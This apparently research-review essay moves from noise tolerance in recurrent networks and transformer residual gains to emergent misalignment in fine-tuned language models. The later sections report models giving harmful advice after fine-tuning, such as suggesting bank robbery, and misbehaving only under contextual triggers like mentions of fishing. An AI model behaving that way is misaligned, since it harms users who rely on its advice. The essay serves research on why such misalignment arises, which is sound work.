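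The most direct recent test of tolerance in a modular network suggests that it comes from redundancy. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built recurrent networks from a chain of identical modules, each with 20, 40, 60 or 80 units. The networks read a stream of bits. One task was to report whether the number of ones among the last *n* bits was odd or even, for every *n* up to 40. The other was to compare the newest bit with earlier ones. After training, Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the connections between modules.

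Networks with larger modules kept more of their accuracy. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the greater redundancy of larger modules, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The way they scaled the noise may account for some of the effect, because its total size at each noise level was fixed regardless of the number of weights. Connecting two 20-unit modules takes 400 weights, and connecting two 80-unit modules takes 6,400, so at the same noise level each weight in the larger network changed by a quarter as much.

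A comparison at equal module size avoids this problem. Hamidi and colleagues trained the connections of some networks directly and generated those of others with a small auxiliary network, loosely modelled on a genome that encodes a brain's wiring. In modules with fewer than 60 units, the generated connections tolerated the noise significantly better, even though training had adjusted far fewer parameters to produce them.

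Hamidi and colleagues built the modules in from the start, so their experiment doesn't show that a need for tolerance creates modules. They also perturbed the connections between modules, while Wentworth's argument is about the parameters hidden inside them.

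## Recurrent networks that must hold a value

The biochemical circuits stored the accumulated error needed for integral feedback as amounts of molecules. In a recurrent neural network, whose units feed signals back to themselves and each other, holding a value usually depends on the weights, so changing them can corrupt the stored value.

### One unit feeding back on itself

Suppose a unit with activity x receives its own output through a weight w, along with an outside input u:

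T·dx/dt = −x + w·x + u

Without feedback, activity fades with time constant T. If w = 1, the first two terms cancel and dx/dt = u/T, so x accumulates the input and holds its value when the input stops. At any other w, the stored value decays or grows with time constant T/|1 − w|, the time it takes to fall to 37% of its starting value or grow 2.7-fold.

| Weight w | What happens to x | Time constant, T = 100 ms | Time constant, T = 20 ms |
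|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Decays | 2 s | 0.4 s |
| 0.99 | Decays | 10 s | 2 s |
| 1 | Stays constant | – | – |
| 1.01 | Grows | 10 s | 2 s |

Integration is thus exact at only one value of w. In a feedback loop, an error in w acts like the leak in a cell's integrator, with leak rate e = (1 − w)/T. For T = 100 ms and w = 0.99, e is 0.1 per second. If the other constants in the earlier feedback circuit are 1, doubling the disturbance from 1 to 2 moves the output from 1 to 1.09. With w = 1.01, the output moves from 1 to 0.89 instead, and the loop stops x from growing without limit but can't remove the error.

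### The fine-tuning problem

Neuroscientists met this difficulty in the circuit that keeps the eyes still. The brainstem receives commands for eye velocity but has to send the muscles a steady signal for eye position, so it must integrate the commands over time. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) proposed that precisely tuned positive feedback gives the circuit a line of steady activity patterns, one for each eye position. According to *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks* (MacNeil and Eliasmith, 2011), the feedback has to be within 1% of its ideal strength to match the observed stability, a 10-second memory. The paper's model of the goldfish circuit has 40 neurons and a synaptic time constant of 100 ms. With a time constant of 20 ms, the value in *Neural integrators for decision making*, the same memory would require an accuracy of 0.2%.

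One proposed solution uses bistable neurons, which stay on or off despite small changes in their input. Ten of them can hold any of 11 levels without an exact weight. But a neuron that does not respond to a small error in the feedback also does not respond to a small input, so the added robustness makes the circuit less sensitive.

Another proposal replaces the loop with a chain of neurons that pass the value along. Over ten steps in a loop, the value passes through the same feedback weight ten times, so a weight that is 1% too high makes the value 10.5% too high. If a chain uses ten separate weights with independent random errors of 1%, the errors partly cancel and the typical total is about 3%. The chain tolerates this noise better, but it needs more weights and holds the value for only ten steps. MacNeil and Eliasmith considered the evidence weak for both bistability and chains in the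 neural systems concerned. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists further proposals, including feedback from sensory errors.

MacNeil and Eliasmith proposed that the brain keeps retuning the weights. Small corrective eye movements show which way the eyes have drifted, and their learning rule adjusts the weights to reduce the drift. In simulations, weights tuned this way held the eyes at least as steadily as weights chosen by linear optimisation. Some biological evidence supports retuning. People who become blind develop poorly tuned integrators, and visual feedback makes the eyes steadier in animals raised in the dark.

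This rule is a kind of integral feedback, because the weight accumulates corrections until the drift stops. The synapse must hold the weight between corrections. Retuning therefore moves the problem of holding a value from neural activity that fades within 100 ms to synapses, which change much more slowly.

### Continuous attractors under perturbation

A continuous attractor is a connected set of steady states to which nearby activity returns. The eye circuit's line is one example, and a ring of states can represent the direction an animal is facing. Activity pushed along the line or ring stays at its new point, so the network can store a continuous value.

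*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two neurons, whose activities x₁ and x₂ cannot be negative. Each neuron receives a constant input of 1 and inhibits the other with strength 1, so every state on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is steady. If both inhibitory weights weaken to 0.99, activity drifts towards the middle of the line, and if both strengthen to 1.01, it drifts towards the ends. In both cases, activity returns to the line about 200 times as fast as it drifts along it, so the line remains as a "slow manifold", a curve or surface along which activity moves slowly.

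Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Fenichel to show that this outcome is general. If a continuous attractor is bounded, its equations are smooth, and activity returns to it at a definite rate, then any small enough change to the equations leaves a slow manifold of the same shape close to the original. Activity still returns to this manifold. The average memory error after time t is at most t times the fastest drift along it.

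This makes the fine-tuning problem less severe, because a slightly mistuned network still works for a while, but a given memory still needs equally accurate tuning. In the one-unit network with w = 0.99 and T = 100 ms, a stored value of 1 drifts at up to 0.1 per second. After two seconds, the upper bound on the error is 0.2 and the actual error is 0.18. Halving the permitted error would still require roughly halving the error in w.

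Over longer times, the outcome depends on where the drift stops. Ságodi and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight in a six-neuron model of a fly's sense of direction. The ring remained, but only 2 to 12 isolated points on it were still steady states, half of them stable. Their number depended on the direction of the weight change and stayed the same over a range of sizes.

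### What training produces

Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks of 64, 128 and 256 units to remember an angle or update it from an angular velocity signal. They used simple recurrent networks and two kinds of gated network, and added noise to the units' activity during training. They analysed the networks whose normalised squared error was below 1%. All the solutions they found had a slow manifold of the right shape, usually a ring with alternating stable and unstable points.

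Memory was generally good for the 256 time steps used in training. After that, the error depended on the number of stable points. With ten evenly spaced stable points, a stored angle would end up 9 degrees off on average and 18 degrees at worst. Networks that did equally well at 256 steps could differ greatly later. Training therefore produced memory that lasted about as long as the task required, with no sign of an exact integrator. Training added noise only to the networks' states, so the result doesn't show how networks would turn out under pressure to tolerate weight changes.

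Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out how gradient descent builds such a memory. Their linear network had to accumulate a random signal while forgetting it at rate c\*. Starting from small weights, the input and output weights first lined up along one direction. Feedback along that direction then strengthened until the network's own forgetting rate c reached c\*. If time is measured in units of T, c equals 1 − w in the one-unit network. With the input and output weights fixed at 1, the loss is

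L(c) = 1/(2c) + 1/(2c\*) − 2/(c + c\*).

Its second derivative at c = c\* is 1/(2c\*³), which is 500 for c\* = 0.1 and 500,000 for c\* = 0.01. Making the memory ten times longer makes the minimum a thousand times sharper, so a preference for flat minima would work against long memories.

Weight noise should shorten the memory too. Suppose c\* is 0.1 and noise moves w up or down by 0.05 with equal probability. The average loss is lowest at c ≈ 0.136, so the best time constant falls from 10T to about 7.4T. Extra leak protects against this noise with the smallest increase in loss, because the loss rises much faster when feedback is too strong than when it is too weak.

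A larger network can protect its memory through redundancy but, as with parallel paths, only against some kinds of noise. Suppose N units share the feedback, with a weight of 1/N between every pair. If independent noise changes each weight by about 5% of its size, the total feedback changes by about 5%/N, or 0.05% for 100 units. If the independent noise instead has a fixed size s on every weight, the feedback changes by about s however many units there are. A 5% change common to all the weights, perhaps from a change in temperature, changes the total feedback by 5%.

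Nobody seems to have trained recurrent networks on a memory task under weight noise and then examined how they hold a value. The closest experiment, in *Learned adaptive properties for mitigation of weight perturbations in embedded spiking networks*, used image recognition. Feedforward networks trained under strong weight perturbations tended to do better under moderate perturbation but worse under low perturbation.

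There is more work on state noise. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) showed that state noise makes training favour the least noisy of many equivalent leaky integrators. If the noise is strong enough and the weights can't grow freely, the best solution is to store nothing. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studied networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. Keeping the weights small favoured a single persistent pattern close to a line attractor, which ordinary training also produced. Keeping activity low favoured chain-like networks that amplified the signal just before the readout, and these were more sensitive to state noise. So a persistent memory can arise from a preference for small weights, even when robustness isn't required.

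No one seems to have trained a network to keep an output at its set point despite constant disturbances and then looked for an integrator in it. That experiment would be the most direct counterpart of the adaptation theorems. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) describes a single self-connected neuron trained to stay at a set point under random noise, but if the noise averages to zero, a constant bias can hold the neuron there without integrating the error.

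Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, trained a recurrent network as a controller. A PID controller combines the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. They built in the integrator, a memory with a fixed self-weight of exactly 1 that accumulates the error, and used training to find the three weights that combine the signals. They also proved that networks with bounded activity can't reproduce the accumulated error for all time, because a constant error makes it grow without limit. This matters less when control succeeds, since the error then goes to zero and the accumulated total stays finite. A bounded network could supply the necessary correction if it could hold that value.

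### Architecture as the exempt part

Cells avoid part of the fine-tuning problem because their chemistry fixes some quantities exactly, such as the one-to-one binding ratio in the antithetic circuit. The one-unit network integrates only if its feedback cancels its decay, and the two can change separately, as in the subtracting circuit.

A neural network's designers can provide an equivalent of fixed chemistry by building in a gain of exactly 1 that training doesn't adjust. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) did this in the LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory cells each feed back on themselves with a fixed weight of 1, while learned gates control what enters and leaves. The fixed weight was meant to stop the training signal from fading or exploding over many steps, and *Understanding LSTM* (2019) reports that the design can learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000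 steps. Changes to the learned weights can't make the stored value decay, though they can let unwanted input in.

Later LSTMs lack this exactness. According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), researchers added a forget gate in 2000, which multiplies the stored value at each step by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the gate's total input. At z = 10, the cell keeps 98.8% of its value after 256 steps, and at z = 9 it keeps 96.9%. If a plain self-weight fell by the same 10%, from 1 to 0.9, practically nothing would remain. The gate never holds a value perfectly, but it holds one well over a wide range of z, while a plain self-weight must be almost exactly 1.

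A gate can also slow decay and feedback together. If a factor s multiplies the whole right-hand side of the one-unit equation, the time constant becomes T/(s·|1 − w|). With T = 100 ms, w = 0.95 and s = 0.01, the memory lasts 200 seconds instead of 2, although w is no more accurate. In *Emergence of memory manifolds*, Can and Krishnamurthy (2021) analysed large networks with random weights and gates that switch fully on or off. Units frozen by closed gates stabilised the others, and the networks had continuous sets of steady states for any gain between 1 and about 3.27, whereas networks without gates have them at only one gain. The result is exact only for perfectly sharp switches, and with real gates the memory eventually disappears (*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, 2020).

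Residual connections carry a transformer's running total from each layer to the next with a gain of exactly 1, much as an LSTM's cell carries a value across time steps. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined a design in which training can change that gain, because the total is split into several streams and each layer learns how to mix them. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the combined gain across layers peaked at about 3,000, and the loss jumped at around step 12,000. An average gain of only 1.14 per layer would compound to about that much over 60 layers. In smaller tests, learned mixing lowered the loss by 0.022, so training could reduce the loss by moving away from a gain of 1, but nothing in the design kept the signal stable afterwards.

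Xie and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column of the mixing matrix to sum to 1. For two streams, such a matrix has the form [[p, 1 − p], [1 − p, p]]. The average of the streams then passes through unchanged for every p from 0 to 1, and training can still adjust p. This is close to what fixed chemistry does in a cell, since the average is conserved exactly over a whole range of parameter values. In practice the conservation is only approximate, because the normalisation rescales the rows and columns a limited number of times. *TBP-mHC* (2026) warns that the remaining error may cause instability, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes variants that meet the condition exactly.

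Normalisation can also steady a recurrent network during training. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), a correction after every update pulls the total strength of each neuron's outgoing connections back towards its starting value. This limits drift in the feedback but doesn't fix it at exactly 1.

These experiments concern stability during training, and none adds noise to the trained weights. With such noise, the protection from normalisation would depend on where the noise enters. If a chip stores p and computes the mixing matrix from it, an error in p leaves the average intact, but if the chip stores the matrix's four entries, each can drift separately and the columns may no longer sum to 1.

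## Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuned language models

A language model can learn the same task in two ways that differ in how well they tolerate changes to the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares two solutions to the task of giving bad medical advice. With the narrow solution, the model misbehaves only on medical questions. Ordinary training produces the general solution, with which the model also misbehaves on unrelated subjects.

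Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can spread bad behaviour beyond the subject of those examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. OpenAI saw a similar effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model's first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

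### A model that gives only bad medical advice

Soligo and colleagues first posted their results in 2025, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They froze the weights of a 48-layer chat model and trained a small addition to layer 24. They tried three kinds of addition:

- A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its running total, whatever the input. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the list has 5,120 numbers.
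- A rank-1 LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + AB, where A is a single column and B a single row.
- A rank-32 adapter has the same form, but A has 32 columns and B has 32 rows.

Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the general solution. The first attempt to get the narrow solution was to mix in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with less bad advice it learned neither behaviour well.

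They succeeded by penalising changes on other subjects directly. Training minimised

(loss on bad medical advice) + β·(KL divergence on other subjects).

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when the two agree. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training data and method | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
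|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

With a weak penalty, some models still learned the general solution but gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the learned addition. The comparison therefore used only models that stayed narrow after this scaling.

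Repeated training on very few examples, about four for a rank-1 adapter, could also produce a narrow model. But such models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

### The stability and efficiency tests

Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency by multiplying each learned addition by a range of factors and recording the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger addition to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

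To measure stability, they replaced each learned vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, then x′ also has the same length but points in a different direction. At ε = 0.5, for example, it has turned by 30 degrees. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. This held for the steering vectors and for both kinds of adapter. In a comment on the post, Soligo reported similar results for adapters in all layers.

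They also removed the KL penalty from narrow models and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to the general solution.

Soligo and colleagues suggest that training favours the general solution because it is more stable and efficient. In a 2025 talk, they cautioned that their measures of these properties lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise.

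### How size affects the stability test

The stability test isn't independent of the efficiency test, because the noise grows with the size of the learned addition. Suppose that each solution is at its best length and that y is as long as x. For small ε, the average rise in loss is then about

½ε²‖x‖²c,

where c is the average curvature in the directions of the noise. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the loss rises by 0.005 for an addition of length 1 and by 0.02 for one of length 2. The longer addition looks four times as fragile, although the loss surface is equally curved around both.

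Since the narrow additions were typically longer, they received more noise and would have looked less stable even with the same curvature. Scaling the noise has an advantage for the adapters, because the result then doesn't change when A is scaled up and B is scaled down by the same factor, as can also be done with a network's layers. A steering vector can't be rescaled this way, so adding noise of the same absolute size to both steering vectors would show how much of the difference in stability remains.

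That would also be closer to the gradient noise in training, which doesn't automatically double when the learned addition doubles in length.

Pretraining could explain why the general addition can be smaller. Soligo and colleagues found that it changed the model's predictions on pretraining data more than a narrow addition of the same size did. The model may already have a strong internal feature for bad behaviour in general, so a small change along it has a large effect. Vetter and colleagues traced features associated with emergent misalignment to pretraining documents (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

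The general solution can tolerate the stability test's noise well and still be very sensitive to changes along its own direction, where a small push has a large effect. The noise mostly avoids that direction because it is perpendicular to the learned addition.

### What the reversion shows

The return to the general solution is not strong evidence that the narrow one is unstable, because a slope in the medical loss would explain it just as well. At the narrow solution, the gradient of the medical loss balances the gradient of the penalty. Removing the penalty leaves only the gradient of the medical loss, so the weights move.

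This happens however flat the loss surface is. For example, suppose a single weight x has a medical loss of ½c(x − 1)² and a penalty of ½βx². Training settles at x = c/(c + β), which is 0.5 when c = β = 0.01. If the penalty is removed, training moves x back to 1, even though the curvature of the medical loss is only 0.01.

The narrow solution was therefore probably not a minimum of the medical loss, which is the loss that ordinary fine-tuning reduces. If so, only the general solution was a minimum of that loss, and the outcome of training did not depend on which of two minima was broader. A commenter on the post made the related point that one should generally expect adding a second objective to worsen performance on the first.

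*BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that the tendency towards broad misalignment can persist under constraints. Constraining selected internal features prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training.

### The cost of a condition

It is still unclear why a model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical examples better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. A co-author suggested in the post's comments that the narrow model must follow a conditional rule, "if the question is medical, give bad advice", and that the loss heavily penalises any failure to recognise a medical question.

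Suppose the general model always gives the harmful answer in the training data a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The conditional model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 when it recognises a question as medical and 0.01 when it doesn't, and it misses 5% of medical questions. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.279, because the loss on each missed question is 4.6.

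A commenter objected that models are good at recognising medical questions. Another replied that the condition can be a disadvantage even without outright mistakes. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, so a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to hedge, while one that gives bad advice regardless of topic can do so with full confidence. If this is right, the narrow model will be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical. The second commenter described the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

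If the explanation is right, it could account for both measurements. Noise that shifts the boundary of the condition would cause more misses, so the narrow model would start with a higher loss, and that loss would rise more when its weights change. The general model's stability would then result from having no condition, rather than being the reason training avoided one.

A steering vector is the same for every input, so it can't contain a test for medical questions. The frozen later layers must supply the condition by responding differently to the same vector in different contexts. The narrow and general vectors also have the same number of entries and are added at the same layer, so neither size nor position explains their different tolerance to parameter changes. The general vector was more tolerant and produced the simpler, unconditional behaviour, which in this case was unwanted.

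### Evidence from other training runs

If training favours the general solution because it is stable, noisier training should favour it more strongly. A result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fits this prediction. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, misalignment fell by 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

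But a lower learning rate also moves the weights less. Open models that became misaligned after training on insecure code had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before the team detected broad misalignment. GPT-4o's slower training may simply have ended at a similar point.

The order of events is also a problem for the efficiency explanation. If the general solution is the most efficient way to lower the loss, it should appear early. It did in training on bad medical advice, where the team couldn't separate it from learning the task, but it usually appeared late in training on insecure code. Soligo and colleagues used medical data for their measurements, so the results may not apply to code.

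Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training runs that reached a low loss without broad misalignment. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules for fine-tuning one 32-billion-parameter model on one dataset of risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, and in most of their experiments misalignment increased as the loss fell. This suggests that the loss matters more than the noise in training, although all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

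The choice of which layer to train can also matter. Soligo noted that training an adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 seemed able to produce a narrow solution, though one that gave little bad medical advice. These layers offer a good test of whether stability determines which solution training finds. If it does, the narrow solution should be more stable than the general one there.

Training data can also favor a conditional solution over a general one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none for a road trip.

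Training on the harmless recipes penalised a model that misbehaved everywhere, so the condition was now worth learning. But the misbehaviour still spread to other subjects whenever the context involved fish or the sea. Asking the narrow models trained by Soligo and colleagues general questions in a medical setting would show whether their misbehaviour spreads in a similar way.

None of these experiments separates stability from loss, which would require a task where the more stable solution has the higher loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that a preference for such a solution is possible in theory, since Bayesian learning might favour a policy that performs worse than the best one.

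### Whether the general solution is really general

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misbehaviour spreads predictably. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

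The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. Still, the pattern suggests that the general solution's misbehaviour fades as prompts become less like the training data, so "unconditional" is too strong a word for this solution.

Li and colleagues also dispute that different datasets lead to the same general solution. Soligo and colleagues had found that the directions associated with misalignment had cosine similarities above 0.8 across datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers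 from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

This is good evidence that the general solution depends on the training data, so its stability may depend on the data too. But Li and colleagues did not add noise to the weights. Their distance measure predicts where misbehaviour will spread, but it does not explain why a solution that spreads has a lower loss than one that doesn't.

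### Replications and other behaviours

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, but its strength varies greatly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The lowest score may reflect an architecture in which the adapters left much of the model untouched. Domingues and colleagues call the reason for such broad generalisation an open question.

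Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show that a comparison of this kind can mislead. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The model seemed to resist becoming misaligned a second time. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the resistance disappeared.

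Nobody seems to have repeated the noise and size tests on a different behaviour. One commenter on the original post reported that changing a model's general manner takes less data and training than teaching it a conditional rule, such as giving good answers only when the user supplies a password. This is informal evidence that adding a condition makes a behaviour harder to train even when the behaviour isn't harmful. Comparing how well models with the general change and models with the conditional rule tolerate weight noise would show whether the difference in stability extends beyond misalignment.
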